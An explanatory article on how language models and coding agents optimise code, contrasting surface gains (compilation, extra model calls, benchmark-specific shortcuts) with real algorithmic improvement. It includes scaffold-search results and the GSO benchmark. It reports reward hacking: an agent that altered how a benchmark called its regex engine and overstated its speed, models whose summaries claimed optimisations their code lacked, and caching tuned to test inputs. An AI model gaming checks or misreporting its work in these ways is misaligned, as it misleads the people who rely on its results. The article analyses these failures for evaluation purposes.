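# Shallow optimisation by language models: telling surface changes to code from real algorithmic improvement

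## What makes an optimisation shallow

Optimising a program means changing it to improve some measure, such as its running time or the number of answers it gets right. Programmers now give much of this work to large language models, which write code on request, and to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run tests by themselves. The models often improve the measure, and sometimes they do so by finding a better way to solve the problem. Other times they make a shallow optimisation, which keeps the same method and gets its gain from using more resources, retuning constants, or adding a shortcut that helps only on the test inputs.

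The metric is the number people use to judge an edit, and the baseline is the program they compare the edited version with. When the metric is running time, people usually report the speedup, which is the old time divided by the new, so 2x means half the time. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) lists nine families of metrics, including memory, energy and network traffic, and notes that an edit can improve one while making another worse.

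Network traffic includes API calls, which are requests from one program to another. The term can mean a request to a language model on a company's servers, where every call costs money. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the cost of one 52-minute session with the coding agent Codex as $23.28 at API prices. The term can also mean a call to a function in a software library (a collection of ready-made code), such as one that sorts a list.

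A substantive improvement gets the same result from less work, or a better result from the same work, for a reason that holds beyond the tested inputs. A shallow optimisation raises the metric without solving the problem in a better way. "Work" here has to mean the steps the method calls for, such as numbers examined, pairs compared or model queries, because if it meant seconds, every speedup would be substantive by definition. An edit that only makes the machine run the same steps faster does not improve the method, however large the gain.

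### A model told to "write better code"

In January 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a programming puzzle that he had made up so that the model could not reproduce an answer from its training data. The program gets a list of a million random whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 and must find the difference between the smallest and largest whose digits add up to 30. The smallest number in that range that qualifies is 3,999 and the largest is 99,930. A list that long nearly always contains both, so the answer is nearly always 95,931.

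Claude's first program is what a beginner would write. It goes through the list, converts each number to text, adds up the digits, and, if they sum to 30, compares the number with the smallest and largest found so far. The baseline time on Woolf's laptop was 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times in a row. Repeating the prompt works, according to Willison (2025) in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*, because a model keeps no memory between prompts. It receives the whole conversation each time, so each request amounts to showing it some code and asking for improvements.

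The first of these rounds brought a 2.7x speedup. Claude replaced the conversion to text with integer arithmetic, and it built a table in advance holding the digit sum of every number up to 100,000. The table is a real improvement in method. A million draws from 100,000 values means that each value turns up about ten times, so 100,000 digit sums now do the job of a million. (Woolf was later surprised that Claude never removed duplicates from the list. The table had already collected much of what that would save.)

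In the second round Claude moved to numpy, a library that works on whole arrays at once, and split the list among several processes. The code crashed at first, but after Woolf fixed it, it ran 5.1x faster than the baseline. In the third round the speedup fell to 4.1x when Claude returned to the slow text conversion and wrapped the result in a new class. In the fourth Claude used numba, a library that compiles Python functions, and the time fell to about 6 milliseconds, a 100x speedup. It also added performance logging, a handler for forced shutdowns and a formatted results display, none of which Woolf had asked for.

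Woolf repeated the experiment with stricter instructions, which demanded "fully optimized" code and threatened the model with a $100 fine. Claude's first version used numpy and numba and reached a 59x speedup. Its next version reached only 9.1x and was wrong, because it added up each number's hexadecimal (base 16) digits instead of its decimal ones. By that rule the smallest qualifying number is 255 and the largest is 99,990, so the program would report a gap of 99,735. The error remained in later versions that reached 65x and 100x, and Claude fixed it only when Woolf pointed it out. The corrected program reached 95x.

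### Cheaper steps and fewer steps

Python normally runs through an interpreter, a program that executes the code piece by piece and checks the type of each value as it goes. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages* describes interpreted languages as trading speed for flexibility. Numba translates the loop into machine instructions, which removes most of the checking. The program still computes the same digit sums, but each one takes less time.

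There is another way to speed up the first program, which Claude did not find in either run. Woolf's own list of missed ideas leaves it out too. Before adding up any digits, check whether the number could change the answer:

```
for num in numbers:
    if num < smallest or num > largest:
        if digit_sum(num) == 30:
            smallest = min(smallest, num)
            largest = max(largest, num)
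```

A number between the current smallest and largest is irrelevant, whatever its digit sum. Once the loop has found 3999 and 99930, only the 3,998 values below and 70 above pass the comparison, about 4% of the 100,000 possible values. Over a whole random list, the program gets the same result by computing roughly 43,000 digit sums instead of a million. The saving doesn't depend on the number 30 or on this particular list, but it does depend on order. If the list is sorted from high to low, every number is a new low, so the check saves nothing, though the answer is still right.

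Whether a change is shallow also depends on the program it is added to. The five-line check is a substantive improvement to Claude's first program because it removes most of the slow steps. It is hardly worth adding to the version with the table, where it only removes lookups that take almost no time.

A newer model came closer to exploiting the structure of the puzzle but implemented the idea incorrectly. *Claude 4 Sonnet vs. Primes* (Woolf, 2025) describes a May 2025 rerun in which the model proposed to stop reading once it had found the smallest and largest possible answers. Done correctly, this would end the search after about 150,000 numbers on average. But the code checks for 99993, whose digits sum to 39, not the required 30, so it never stops early. Another function in the same reply stops as soon as it finds 3999. About half the time it has not yet reached 99930, so it returns the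 wrong gap.

In *Claude 4 Sonnet (temp=1) vs. Primes (not in original dataset)*, the model correctly worked out the stopping values for a variant of the task with numbers up to 500,000 and a digit sum of 37. But it put the early exit in a branch that runs only for lists of 100,000 numbers or fewer, so the exit is never used on a list of a million. It then estimated a gain of roughly 1000x without measuring it. In the "temp=0" transcript of the same variant, the closing summary lists early termination among the optimisations, but the code contains none. Anyone who reads only the summaries of these replies will credit the model with a better method than its code uses.

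### Growth rates and constant factors

Computer scientists usually compare methods by growth rate, which is how the number of steps rises as the input gets longer. For a list of *n* numbers, a method that looks at each number once takes time proportional to *n*, written O(*n*). A method that compares every number with every other takes time proportional to *n*², so doubling the list quadruples the time. A change from *n*² to *n* is one of the clearest signs of a substantive improvement, because the speedup increases as the input grows. A constant-factor gain divides the time by roughly the same amount at every length and does not change the growth rate.

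Woolf's puzzle shows that growth rate alone doesn't determine whether an optimisation is deep or shallow. The compiled loop and the loop that checks before adding digits are both O(*n*), since both have to look at every number in the list. Near the end of the stricter run, Claude described its code as at the "theoretical minimum time complexity possible for this problem". This was correct about growth rates, since in the worst case no program can skip part of the list, but it was no reason to stop looking for improvements. Sorting the list and searching inwards from both ends, an idea Woolf had expected to see, has a worse growth rate, *n* log *n* with the usual methods, even though it examines very few digit sums.

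Constant factors can also be huge. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a 2023 lecture by Tao Schardl at MIT, compares several versions of a program that multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The Python version takes 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. Rewriting it in C reduces that to 1,156 seconds. Changing the order of the three nested loops brings it to 178, and turning on the compiler's optimisation flags brings it to 55, for a total speedup of 385x. Every version performs the same 69 billion or so multiplications. Reordering the loops helps because the program then reads data in the order in which memory holds it, so the processor spends less time waiting. Someone who counts trips to memory as steps could reasonably call that change substantive.

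A big speedup is weak evidence of a new method, because an old method can also be the fastest available if it is written in a fast language and tuned hard. In minimaxir (2026), Woolf argues instead that code faster than anything in existence must use an original approach. He reports that newer agents, writing in the compiled language Rust, produced a version of UMAP, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, that runs 9 to 30 times faster than the standard Python package. Their version was also 2 to 10 times faster than another Rust package, which is better evidence because the choice of language can't explain the difference. But even that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a new idea and how much from tuning.

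### Amdahl's law

An edit usually speeds up one part of a program, and the rest goes on taking as long as before. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall result. In the notation that Saylor Academy uses,

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where *p* is the share of the original running time spent in the part that the edit improves, *s* is the speedup of that part, and *S* is the speedup of the whole. Take a function that accounts for 20% of the running time. Make it twice as fast and the program gains 1.11x. Make it ten times as fast and the gain is 1.22x. If the function took no time at all, the remaining 80% would still be there, and 1/0.8 is 1.25. No edit to that function, however clever, can do better than 1.25x overall.

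The law can also be used to work backwards from a speedup. Claude's first round gave 2.7x, so the parts it changed must have taken at least 1 − 1/2.7, or 63%, of the original time. Much of the rest was probably spent generating random numbers, which isn't part of the puzzle. The first program draws its million numbers inside the same function that searches them, and the round-one program still draws them one at a time. The round-two program uses Numpy to draw them in bulk, which reduces the measured time but doesn't make the search any faster.

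Suppose digit sums took two-thirds of the first program's running time. Checking each number before summing its digits would cut the number of digit sums about 23-fold, and by Amdahl's law the program would run about 2.8x faster. Numba and the changes around it made the program 100x faster. On this puzzle, the algorithmic improvement would therefore have given a much smaller speedup than the surface changes, so the size of a speedup can't be used to measure an optimisation's depth.

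### Hard cases

Calling a better library routine sometimes changes a program's method and sometimes only runs the same method faster. If a program compares every pair of items to find duplicates, and an edit has it call a library's sorting function instead, the number of steps falls. That improvement is substantive even though somebody else wrote the sort, because the definition concerns the program, not who deserves credit. Woolf's nndex, a small agent-written library that finds the stored items most similar to a query, is an example of the second case. It works by multiplying and adding long rows of numbers. After several passes it tied with numpy, which uses BLAS, a family of heavily tuned routines, for that arithmetic. Woolf then had the agent add BLAS to nndex, and single queries ran at 1 to 5 times numpy's speed. Only the macOS version has BLAS so far, and numpy is still faster on Windows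 and Linux. So a good part of nndex's lead appears to come from BLAS, which does the same arithmetic faster.

A cache, a store of earlier results kept for reuse, saves time only when requests repeat, so its value depends on whether users repeat them or only the benchmark does. Claude's table of digit sums is a cache that uses about 100 kilobytes of memory, and it saves time within a single run because the list contains many repeats. If a cache instead stored the final answer for each list, a benchmark that timed the same list a hundred times would show a large speedup, but a user who brought a new list every time would get no benefit. Woolf saw a milder form of this problem with the 2026 agents, whose caching made the benchmark runs depend on one another. He did not regard this as cheating, but he added a standing instruction against it.

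A program can also become more accurate by doing more work. One that asks a language model a question five times and returns the most common answer, a technique called majority voting, will often score higher than one that asks once, but it makes five times as many paid calls. The flyingpenguin post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* cites a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' scores on software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity tasks rose with the number of tokens (pieces of text) and attempts that the testers allowed. A higher score that comes from more work does not meet the definition of a substantive gain. To meet it, the program would have to beat the old one on an equal budget.

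An optimisation can also trade accuracy for speed. Woolf's later optimisation prompt has the agent measure a baseline before changing anything, then allows it to lose up to 5% on accuracy. An agent that uses this allowance produces a slightly worse result, rather than the same result from less work. Whether the extra speed is worth the loss depends on what the user needs.

A shallow edit may still be worth merging into a project's code. Compiling a slow loop with numba can take one extra line, and it makes the program faster for everyone who runs it. It also adds a dependency to maintain and sometimes makes the code harder to read. A project can weigh these drawbacks against the speedup without claiming that the method has improved.

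### Where reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The compiled loop is shallow, but it isn't reward hacking, because it returns the right answer faster even on lists that nobody has tested. By contrast, a program with the single line "return 95931" doesn't read the list at all. It would be right on all but about one random list in 11,000, so it would pass an ordinary set of tests, and it would be faster than anything Claude wrote. Patches that pass tests without doing the work are the plainest form of reward hacking in code. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes both reward hacking and data contamination, where the model has already seen the answers in training, as ways of solving a benchmark that fail to predict real-world usefulness.

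Some versions fall between the compiled loop and the one-line program and are harder to classify. A program could first look for 3999 and 99930 in the list, return 95,931 if both are there, and otherwise run the full search. This is a fast path, a branch that handles some inputs quickly and sends the rest to the old code. It always gives the correct answer and is nearly always faster on lists like Woolf's, but it wastes time on a list of fifty numbers. It is a good edit if Woolf's users really do have a million numbers each, but if the million numbers were only a convenient test, it optimises for the test rather than for real use. Judging the edit requires knowing what the program is for, because the code is the same in both cases.

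An agent can drift far into shallow optimisation without being asked to. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the engineer Dan Luu describes leaving an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop for a month to build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The instructions told the agent not to overfit the engine to the benchmark's own cases, but Luu hardly supervised it. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the standard Rust engine on a respected benchmark suite. On held-out test cases, which had played no part in building the engine, it was 10 times slower, excluding searches that took too long to finish.

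Overfitting of this sort still counts as shallow optimisation, since the engine does search text and is fast on some of it. But Luu then discovered that the agent had also changed how the benchmark called the engine, which is reward hacking by any definition because it alters the measurement. The change allowed optimisations that the suite's own procedure rules out. By then he had told the agent that a held-out set existed, and the engine had improved to 2.4 times slower than Rust's on it. Once the calling procedure was corrected, the engine was also slower than Rust's on the original suite, by a factor of 1.5.

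One of Luu's later finds is harder to classify. When counting the matches of a pattern that means, roughly, "everything from the start of the text to the end", the engine returned the count without looking at the text. Luu lists this as cheating. However, any ordinary text contains exactly one such match, so the shortcut gives the same result with less work, even on inputs nobody has tested. It is arguably a substantive change to a regex engine, if rarely useful, but it is worthless as an entry in a benchmark meant to time how fast engines get through text.

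## Agent scaffolds that score higher by calling the model more often

A scaffold is the code around a language model that controls when to call it, what text to send and how to combine the answers. A simple example is a program that takes a majority vote over the model's answers. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffolds are often only a few dozen lines of Python, so a language model can write them. Researchers have built systems that search for good ones automatically. Many of these searches reward accuracy alone, and an easy way to make a scaffold more accurate is to have it call the model more often.

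### How a scaffold search works

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) sets out ADAS, the approach that later work usually starts from. GPT-4o writes the scaffolds, and a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, answers the questions inside them. A framework of under 100 lines handles the model calls, so GPT-4o only has to write one function that takes a question and returns an answer.

The search begins with an archive of scaffolds that people designed, such as self-refine, in which the model criticises its own answer and tries again. In each round, GPT-4o reads the archive, including the scores, and proposes a scaffold meant to be new and interesting. It writes the code and revises it twice. The system runs the new scaffold on a set of validation questions and adds it to the archive with its score. After 25 or 30 rounds, the researchers take the top scorers. A run cost $300 to $500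 in API fees, mostly for testing the candidates.

Scores rose a good deal in two of the four subjects Hu and colleagues tried. On grade-school maths problems in several languages, the best scaffold from the search got 53.4% right, against 39.0% for the best hand-designed one. On a reading test it scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8. The gains on science questions and on a general-knowledge exam were three or four points. The search optimised only for accuracy, and Hu and colleagues left cost to future work.

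They also ran the search on small puzzles from ARC, where the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They printed the winning scaffold in full, so its calls can be counted. It first asks GPT-3.5 for five programs that might solve the puzzle, runs each on the puzzle's examples, and drops any program that gets none of them right. For each survivor it makes seven more calls: one for "human-like" feedback, three to reviewers in the roles of efficiency, readability and simplicity expert, and three to revise the program. A last call produces the final answer. With *s* survivors, the scaffold makes 6 + 7*s* calls, or between 6 and 41 per puzzle. It solved 13.7% of the puzzles. The best hand-designed scaffold on GPT-3.5, which samples five answers and combines them, solved 8.0%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap.

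One line of the code makes it doubtful that the reviewers help much. To avoid repetition, the scaffold splits all the feedback into single words, removes the duplicates and joins the rest in whatever order Python stores them. The model that revises the program therefore gets a scrambled list of words instead of the reviewers' advice. The scaffold also makes up to twenty attempts at the program and checks each one against the examples. The check is sensible, but the rest of the gain may come from trying more often. Removing the reviewers and measuring again could settle the question, but the paper doesn't include this ablation.

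### Why extra calls are the easy gain

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model picks the right one with probability *p*, and repeated calls are independent of each other. A majority of five is right when at least three of the five answers are right, which happens with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For *p* = 0.6 this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68.3%. The program gains more than eight percentage points by calling the model five times as often, although the model is no more likely to be right on any single call. For *p* = 0.4 the same formula gives 31.7%, so if the model is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often.

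A model that averages 60% can have some questions where voting helps and others where it hurts. If it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, a majority vote of five calls raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.1% and lowers it on the hard half to 16.3%. The overall score falls to 57.7%, slightly worse than a single call, and the vote takes five times as many calls.

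Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to scatter. If the model is right 40% of the time and no two wrong answers ever agree, two right answers out of five are enough to win, and the vote succeeds at least 66% of the time. In practice, a common slip can lead several attempts to the same wrong number, so the true gain is smaller. This scatter still helps to explain why voting is a strong baseline in competition maths.

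A search that selects only for accuracy is therefore likely to find voting, even though voting is a shallow improvement. *EvoAlloc* (2026), which presents a method for making such searches cheaper, includes an evolved AIME scaffold that samples eight solutions at three levels of randomness and returns the most frequent answer.

### Searched scaffolds against a plain vote

Some searches do limit the number of calls. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) allowed at most ten per question when they evolved scaffolds for the thirty AIME problems of 2024. Their system, of the same name, has language models rewrite programs, scores the results and builds on the good ones. After 75 rounds it had a scaffold that uses seven calls. Three "experts" with different styles each solve the problem, a sceptical reviewer checks each solution, and an "editor-in-chief" writes the final answer. Lange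 and colleagues reported that this scaffold beat majority voting and also helped on AIME problems from other years and with other models. Another scaffold used all ten calls and did about equally well, which suggests that the arrangement of the calls matters as well as their number.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this more stringently in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve's scaffold with one from ADAS and one from a much cruder search, which repeatedly asks a model for a scaffold without showing it earlier results and keeps the one that scores best. They also wrote two simple scaffolds by hand that take a majority vote, one over five calls and the other over ten. No scaffold could make more than ten calls per question. The searches used the 2024 problems to choose a scaffold, and the thirty 2025 problems were held out for testing. Risi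 works at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, and Lange helped with the runs, so the comparison was not hostile to ShinkaEvolve.

Gideoni and colleagues first scored every scaffold three times on each set of problems, as ShinkaEvolve does during its search, and then scored them all again ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Scaffold | Calls per question | 2024, scored 3 times | 2025, scored 3 times | 2024, scored 10 times | 2025, scored 10 times |
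|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 5 | 28.9 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Majority of 10 | 10 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 28.7 |
| ADAS | up to 10 | 26.7 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 7 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Random sampling | up to 10 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

On the 2024 problems, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling both look better than the vote of ten after three scorings, but after ten scorings they are well behind it and also behind the vote of five. On the held-out problems, none of the three searched scaffolds matches the vote of ten under either scoring. Gideoni and colleagues describe all three as worse than majority vote, but this is true only for the vote of ten. Random sampling beat the vote of five by about a point in the first scoring, and ShinkaEvolve beat it by about a point in the second. A gap that small means little, because the accuracy of a vote of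 five has a standard deviation of more than one point even after ten scorings.

ShinkaEvolve's seven calls put it between the two votes in cost, and its 25.7% puts it between them in accuracy. A straight line from 25.0% at five calls to 28.7% at ten passes through about 26.5% at seven. So the experts, the reviewers and the editor do roughly as well as one would expect from seven people-free, undirected attempts at the problem. (Counting calls is also generous to ShinkaEvolve, since the reviewers and the editor have to read the earlier solutions, and API users pay for text that the model reads.)

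Random sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues estimated a 49% chance that a single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beats a single run of the random sampler's. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had already found something similar for ADAS in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. Over four benchmarks, the scaffolds ADAS designed when the model saw its whole archive averaged 52.2 on held-out questions, compared with 55.9 when the model saw only the seven hand-designed scaffolds and none of its own earlier designs.

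### Selection by luck

When Gideoni and colleagues scored the same searched scaffolds again on the same 2024 problems, accuracy fell, while the two hand-written votes rose by about five points. Only the searched scaffolds had been chosen for their scores. A search picks the candidate with the highest score, which can reflect luck as well as quality, and luck is likely to raise the winner's score more when there are more candidates.

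If 75 scaffolds, one for each of ShinkaEvolve's rounds, all have a true accuracy of 25%, and each is scored three times on thirty questions, some will score higher than others by chance. Treating the 90 results for each scaffold as independent, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 90), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 75 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be about 36% accurate. The search's progress chart will show a gain of about 11 points, although no scaffold is better than another. If the winner is scored again, its measured accuracy will probably be near 25%.

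This is close to what happened to the randomly sampled scaffold, which fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. However, the example exaggerates the effect in one respect, because all the candidates are tested on the same thirty questions, and questions that a scaffold always or never solves add no noise to its score. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a vote of five would need more than 60 scorings to bring its standard deviation down to half a point. That implies about 2.2 points for three scorings, and the best of 75 equal candidates would then look about 30% accurate instead of 36%. A scaffold that doesn't average over several answers is noisier than a vote, so its figure is probably between the two.

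Luck of this kind also affects the ADAS results on ARC. Hu and colleagues chose their three top scaffolds by accuracy on the test puzzles themselves, so the 13.7% is probably a little too high. El and colleagues used separate questions for the search and the final test. When the search drew on its seven best earlier designs, the winning scaffold averaged 60.3 over four benchmarks during the search and 55.2 on held-out questions. Some of that drop could be because the held-out questions were harder. Most of the advantage survived, since the best hand-designed scaffold averaged 49.0 on the same questions. But on the science benchmark, where the search used only 32 questions, the winner fell from 33.8% to 28.5%, below the hand-designed scaffold's 30.0%.

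Scoring every candidate 60 times instead of three would take twenty times as much compute, so Gideoni and colleagues propose an evaluation cascade. The search scores every scaffold on a few questions, then rescores only the promising ones on more questions to check whether their advantage holds up. For a final comparison, they recommend at least 300 answers per scaffold, which is ten passes through a year's AIME. With a cascade, random sampling found a scaffold that got 30.7% on the 2024 problems and 29.0% on the held-out ones. This was a better pick than any of the searches had made without a cascade, and it roughly matched the vote of ten, which got 28.7% on the held-out problems.

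*EvoAlloc* also uses two stages, but to save money. It tries a candidate on eight problems to decide whether the full test is worth running. The full test is three passes through the same thirty problems that the search uses, so the two stages don't make the winner's score any more trustworthy.

Consulting the scorer less often may also help, because each noisy score is another chance to mistake luck for progress. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), where models had to build agents on their own, the more successful runs called the scorer sparingly and worked longer between calls. This is only a correlation, and the weaker runs had other problems, such as settling on a minimal design too early.

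### Agents that edit their own code

The scaffolds described so far use little more than a model and some prompts to answer questions. A coding agent also has tools for opening files, changing them and running commands, so it can be improved in other ways than by adding attempts. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had an agent improve its own source code over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. In each round, the best version so far studied the earlier results, chose something to improve and wrote the next version. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, the score rose from 17% to a high of 53%.

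Unlike ADAS, this system counted cost when it ranked the versions. Half of a version's rating came from its benchmark score, a quarter from its cost per problem and a quarter from its running time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds, and a further penalty for running out of time. Under this formula an extra dollar per problem has to bring five more percentage points of accuracy to be worth it. The first version spent $1.91 per problem. Making five attempts at each problem would have added $7.64, so it would have had to raise the score by 38 points just to break even, before counting any extra time. That may be one reason why the agent mostly improved in other ways.

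The original agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow and uses a lot of tokens. It soon wrote itself tools that change only the necessary lines. In round 9 it added a tool that parses the code to find where a function or variable is defined. The SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that round, while the average cost stayed at $2.03 per problem. The version that scored 53% cost $2.20, and the last one scored 51% at $1.70, less than the agent had cost at the start. The costs are averages over all four benchmarks in the experiment, so the cost of a SWE-bench task alone may have changed differently. This is one of the clearest examples in this area of a better result without more work, because an agent that can look up a definition doesn't have to search for it.

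The gain from 17% to 53% somewhat overstates the improvement. The 53% is the highest of 16 noisy scores, each from only 50 tasks, and the version just before it scored 27%. The average from round 9 onwards, about 45%, is probably a better estimate of the later versions' performance. The starting agent was also weak, since it lacked an ordinary editing tool. The definition finder suits these benchmarks particularly well because they consist mostly of Python code, as Robeyns and colleagues point out. The improvement still isn't shallow, because luck can't plausibly account for a rise from 17% to 45% and the new tools would be useful in any Python project.

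Robeyns and colleagues also tried the agent on AIME and on graduate-level science questions, where there are no files to edit. The additions this time included a symbolic calculator, an independent verifier and a cross-checker, but the scores barely changed. The agent passed many of the problems to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on the science questions, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

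The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a more mixed case. It too is a coding agent that rewrites itself, and its SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50%. Some of its edits gave it better tools for viewing and changing files. Another had it write several candidate solutions and choose among them, which improves accuracy by making extra attempts. We can't tell from the overall score how much each edit contributed.

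### Accuracy with a price attached

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that researchers should report an agent's cost along with its accuracy. It found that on a set of short programming tasks, simple strategies such as retrying after a failure could match elaborate agents at a much lower cost. The ARC Prize leaderboard now shows the cost per task next to each score, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports what each agent cost to run.

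El and colleagues turned the idea into a break-even calculation. Say that a hand-designed scaffold costs *c*₀ per question and gets a fraction *a*₀ of them right, and that a searched one costs *c*₁ and gets *a*₁ right after a search costing *C*. Over *n* questions, the searched scaffold is cheaper per correct answer when

(C + n·c₁) / (n·a₁) < c₀ / a₀

As *n* grows, the calls used in the search matter less, but the searched scaffold can only be more efficient if *c*₁/*a*₁ is below *c*₀/*a*₀. The vote of five is less efficient at any *n*, because it takes 7.3 calls per correct answer, while a single call that is right 60% of the time takes 1.7.

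El and colleagues calculated the break-even point for scaffolds from ADAS-style searches and found that two of the four benchmarks broke even, at around 15,000 questions each. On those two, the search had found a scaffold that was cheaper per correct answer than the best hand-designed one, so the gain wasn't just from extra spending. On the other two, maths and science, no number of questions would have paid back the cost of the search. The searched scaffolds for maths were as much as 15 points more accurate on held-out questions, but not by enough to make up for their higher running cost.

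Cost per correct answer is a reasonable measure if a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones, but not if somebody is going to act on the wrong ones, because it treats a wrong answer as merely a waste of money. The vote of five uses four extra calls to raise the chance of a right answer by 8.3 percentage points, so it is worth buying when a right answer is worth at least the price of about 48 calls more than a wrong one. If a call costs one cent, that is 48 cents, and a right answer is worth more than that for many questions. A company can honestly sell such a vote as a more accurate service if it states the price, but it would be misleading to present the vote as a better method of solving the problem.

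Imbue (2026), an AI company, reports the cost per task of its evolutionary system on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC puzzles. The system raised the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67 per task, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42. Imbue describes the second result as comparable in both score and cost to stronger models such as GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting. A buyer could therefore get about the same accuracy for about the same money by using a better model without the evolutionary system, which makes the improvement a much smaller discovery than the scores alone suggest.

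There is also evidence that the arrangement of the calls can matter more than their number. Hu and colleagues ran the scaffolds that ADAS had found with GPT-3.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The elaborate ARC winner with all the reviewers solved 38.7% of the puzzles, no better than plain self-refine, which makes at most 11 calls and solved 39.3%. Another scaffold from the same search, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, solved 48.3%. Scaffolds from the maths search also carried over to a different set of maths problems, where the best one scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed scaffold. A gap that large on new problems is unlikely to be luck, but extra calls could explain part of it, because Hu and colleagues didn't hold the number of calls equal.

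Showing that a scaffold is better requires comparing it with the plain method on the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues came close to this on AIME by limiting every scaffold to ten calls. The best scaffold that any search found only matched the result of asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

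## The GSO benchmark: compiler flags, wrappers and narrow shortcuts

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), short for Global Software Optimization, is a benchmark of 102 tasks in speeding up existing software libraries. It compares a model's edit with an expert patch, the change that one of the library's own developers made to speed up the same code. The tasks come from ten open-source codebases, and 70 of the tasks are from NumPy and pandas, Python's usual libraries for numerical arrays and data tables.

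### What counts as a success

To find tasks, Shetty and colleagues had a language model search the projects' histories for changes that seemed meant to improve speed. The model wrote performance tests for each change, and the researchers ran them on the code before and after the change. They kept the changes that gave a clear speedup on several tests, then reviewed these by hand. In early trials, models could see from the test scripts that a function would be called repeatedly with the same arguments, so they cached the answer. The researchers removed the hint and moved the repetition outside the script.

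The agent gets the old code, build instructions, one performance test and three hours. According to the prompt, it should keep the library's behaviour the same and not over-optimise for the test's inputs. Other tests stay hidden until scoring. A patch succeeds if its output is correct and it achieves at least 95% of the expert patch's speedup.

The tasks are much larger than the bug fixes in most coding benchmarks. The median expert patch changes 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified. About 60% of the tasks involve languages other than Python, mostly C and C++. NumPy and similar libraries have a Python interface and a compiled core that does most of the computation, so the slow code is often several layers below the function named in the test.

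*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median expert speedup of 2.43x. On a task with that speedup, an agent needs about 2.3x to succeed, so a patch that doubles the speed with a better algorithm fails, while one that reaches 2.4x by tuning passes. The score therefore shows whether an agent matched the expert's speed, but somebody has to read the patch to find out how.

### Harmonic and geometric means

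Each task has several performance tests, and a patch can speed up one while slowing down another. Shetty and colleagues combine the results with a harmonic mean. For speedups *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, which is a speedup of 0.1. The geometric mean, which earlier work used, is √(0.1 × 1000), or 10, so the patch looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean is 2 / (10 + 0.001), or about 0.2. If each test originally took one second, the two together now take 10.001 seconds instead of 2, which is about five times slower. The harmonic mean gives the speedup of a workload that originally spent equal time on each test.

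GSO measures speedup relative to the expert's version of the code, so a speedup of 1 is a tie with the expert. Suppose the expert patch makes all five of a task's tests 2x faster, while an agent adds a fast path that makes the one test it can see 1,000x faster and does nothing for the other four. The agent's speedups are then 500 on one test and 0.5 on each of the others. Their geometric mean is 1.99, which would rate the agent's patch as about twice as fast as the expert's. Their harmonic mean is 0.62, so the patch fails. Even if the fast path took no time at all, the harmonic mean would be only 0.625, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one part of a program.

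This protection depends on the hidden tests. If all five happen to use the fast path, the patch passes under either mean.

### Compiler flags

Shetty and colleagues use the term "lazy optimizations" for trivial edits that an agent makes instead of looking for a more substantial improvement. One of their examples comes from Pillow-SIMD, a version of the image library Pillow that the developers tuned for speed. The task was to speed up alpha compositing, which blends a partly transparent image with the one behind it. OpenAI's o4-mini changed only the compiler flags in one line of the build file:

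```
- extra_compile_args=["-msse4"]
+ extra_compile_args=["-mavx2", "-O3"]
```

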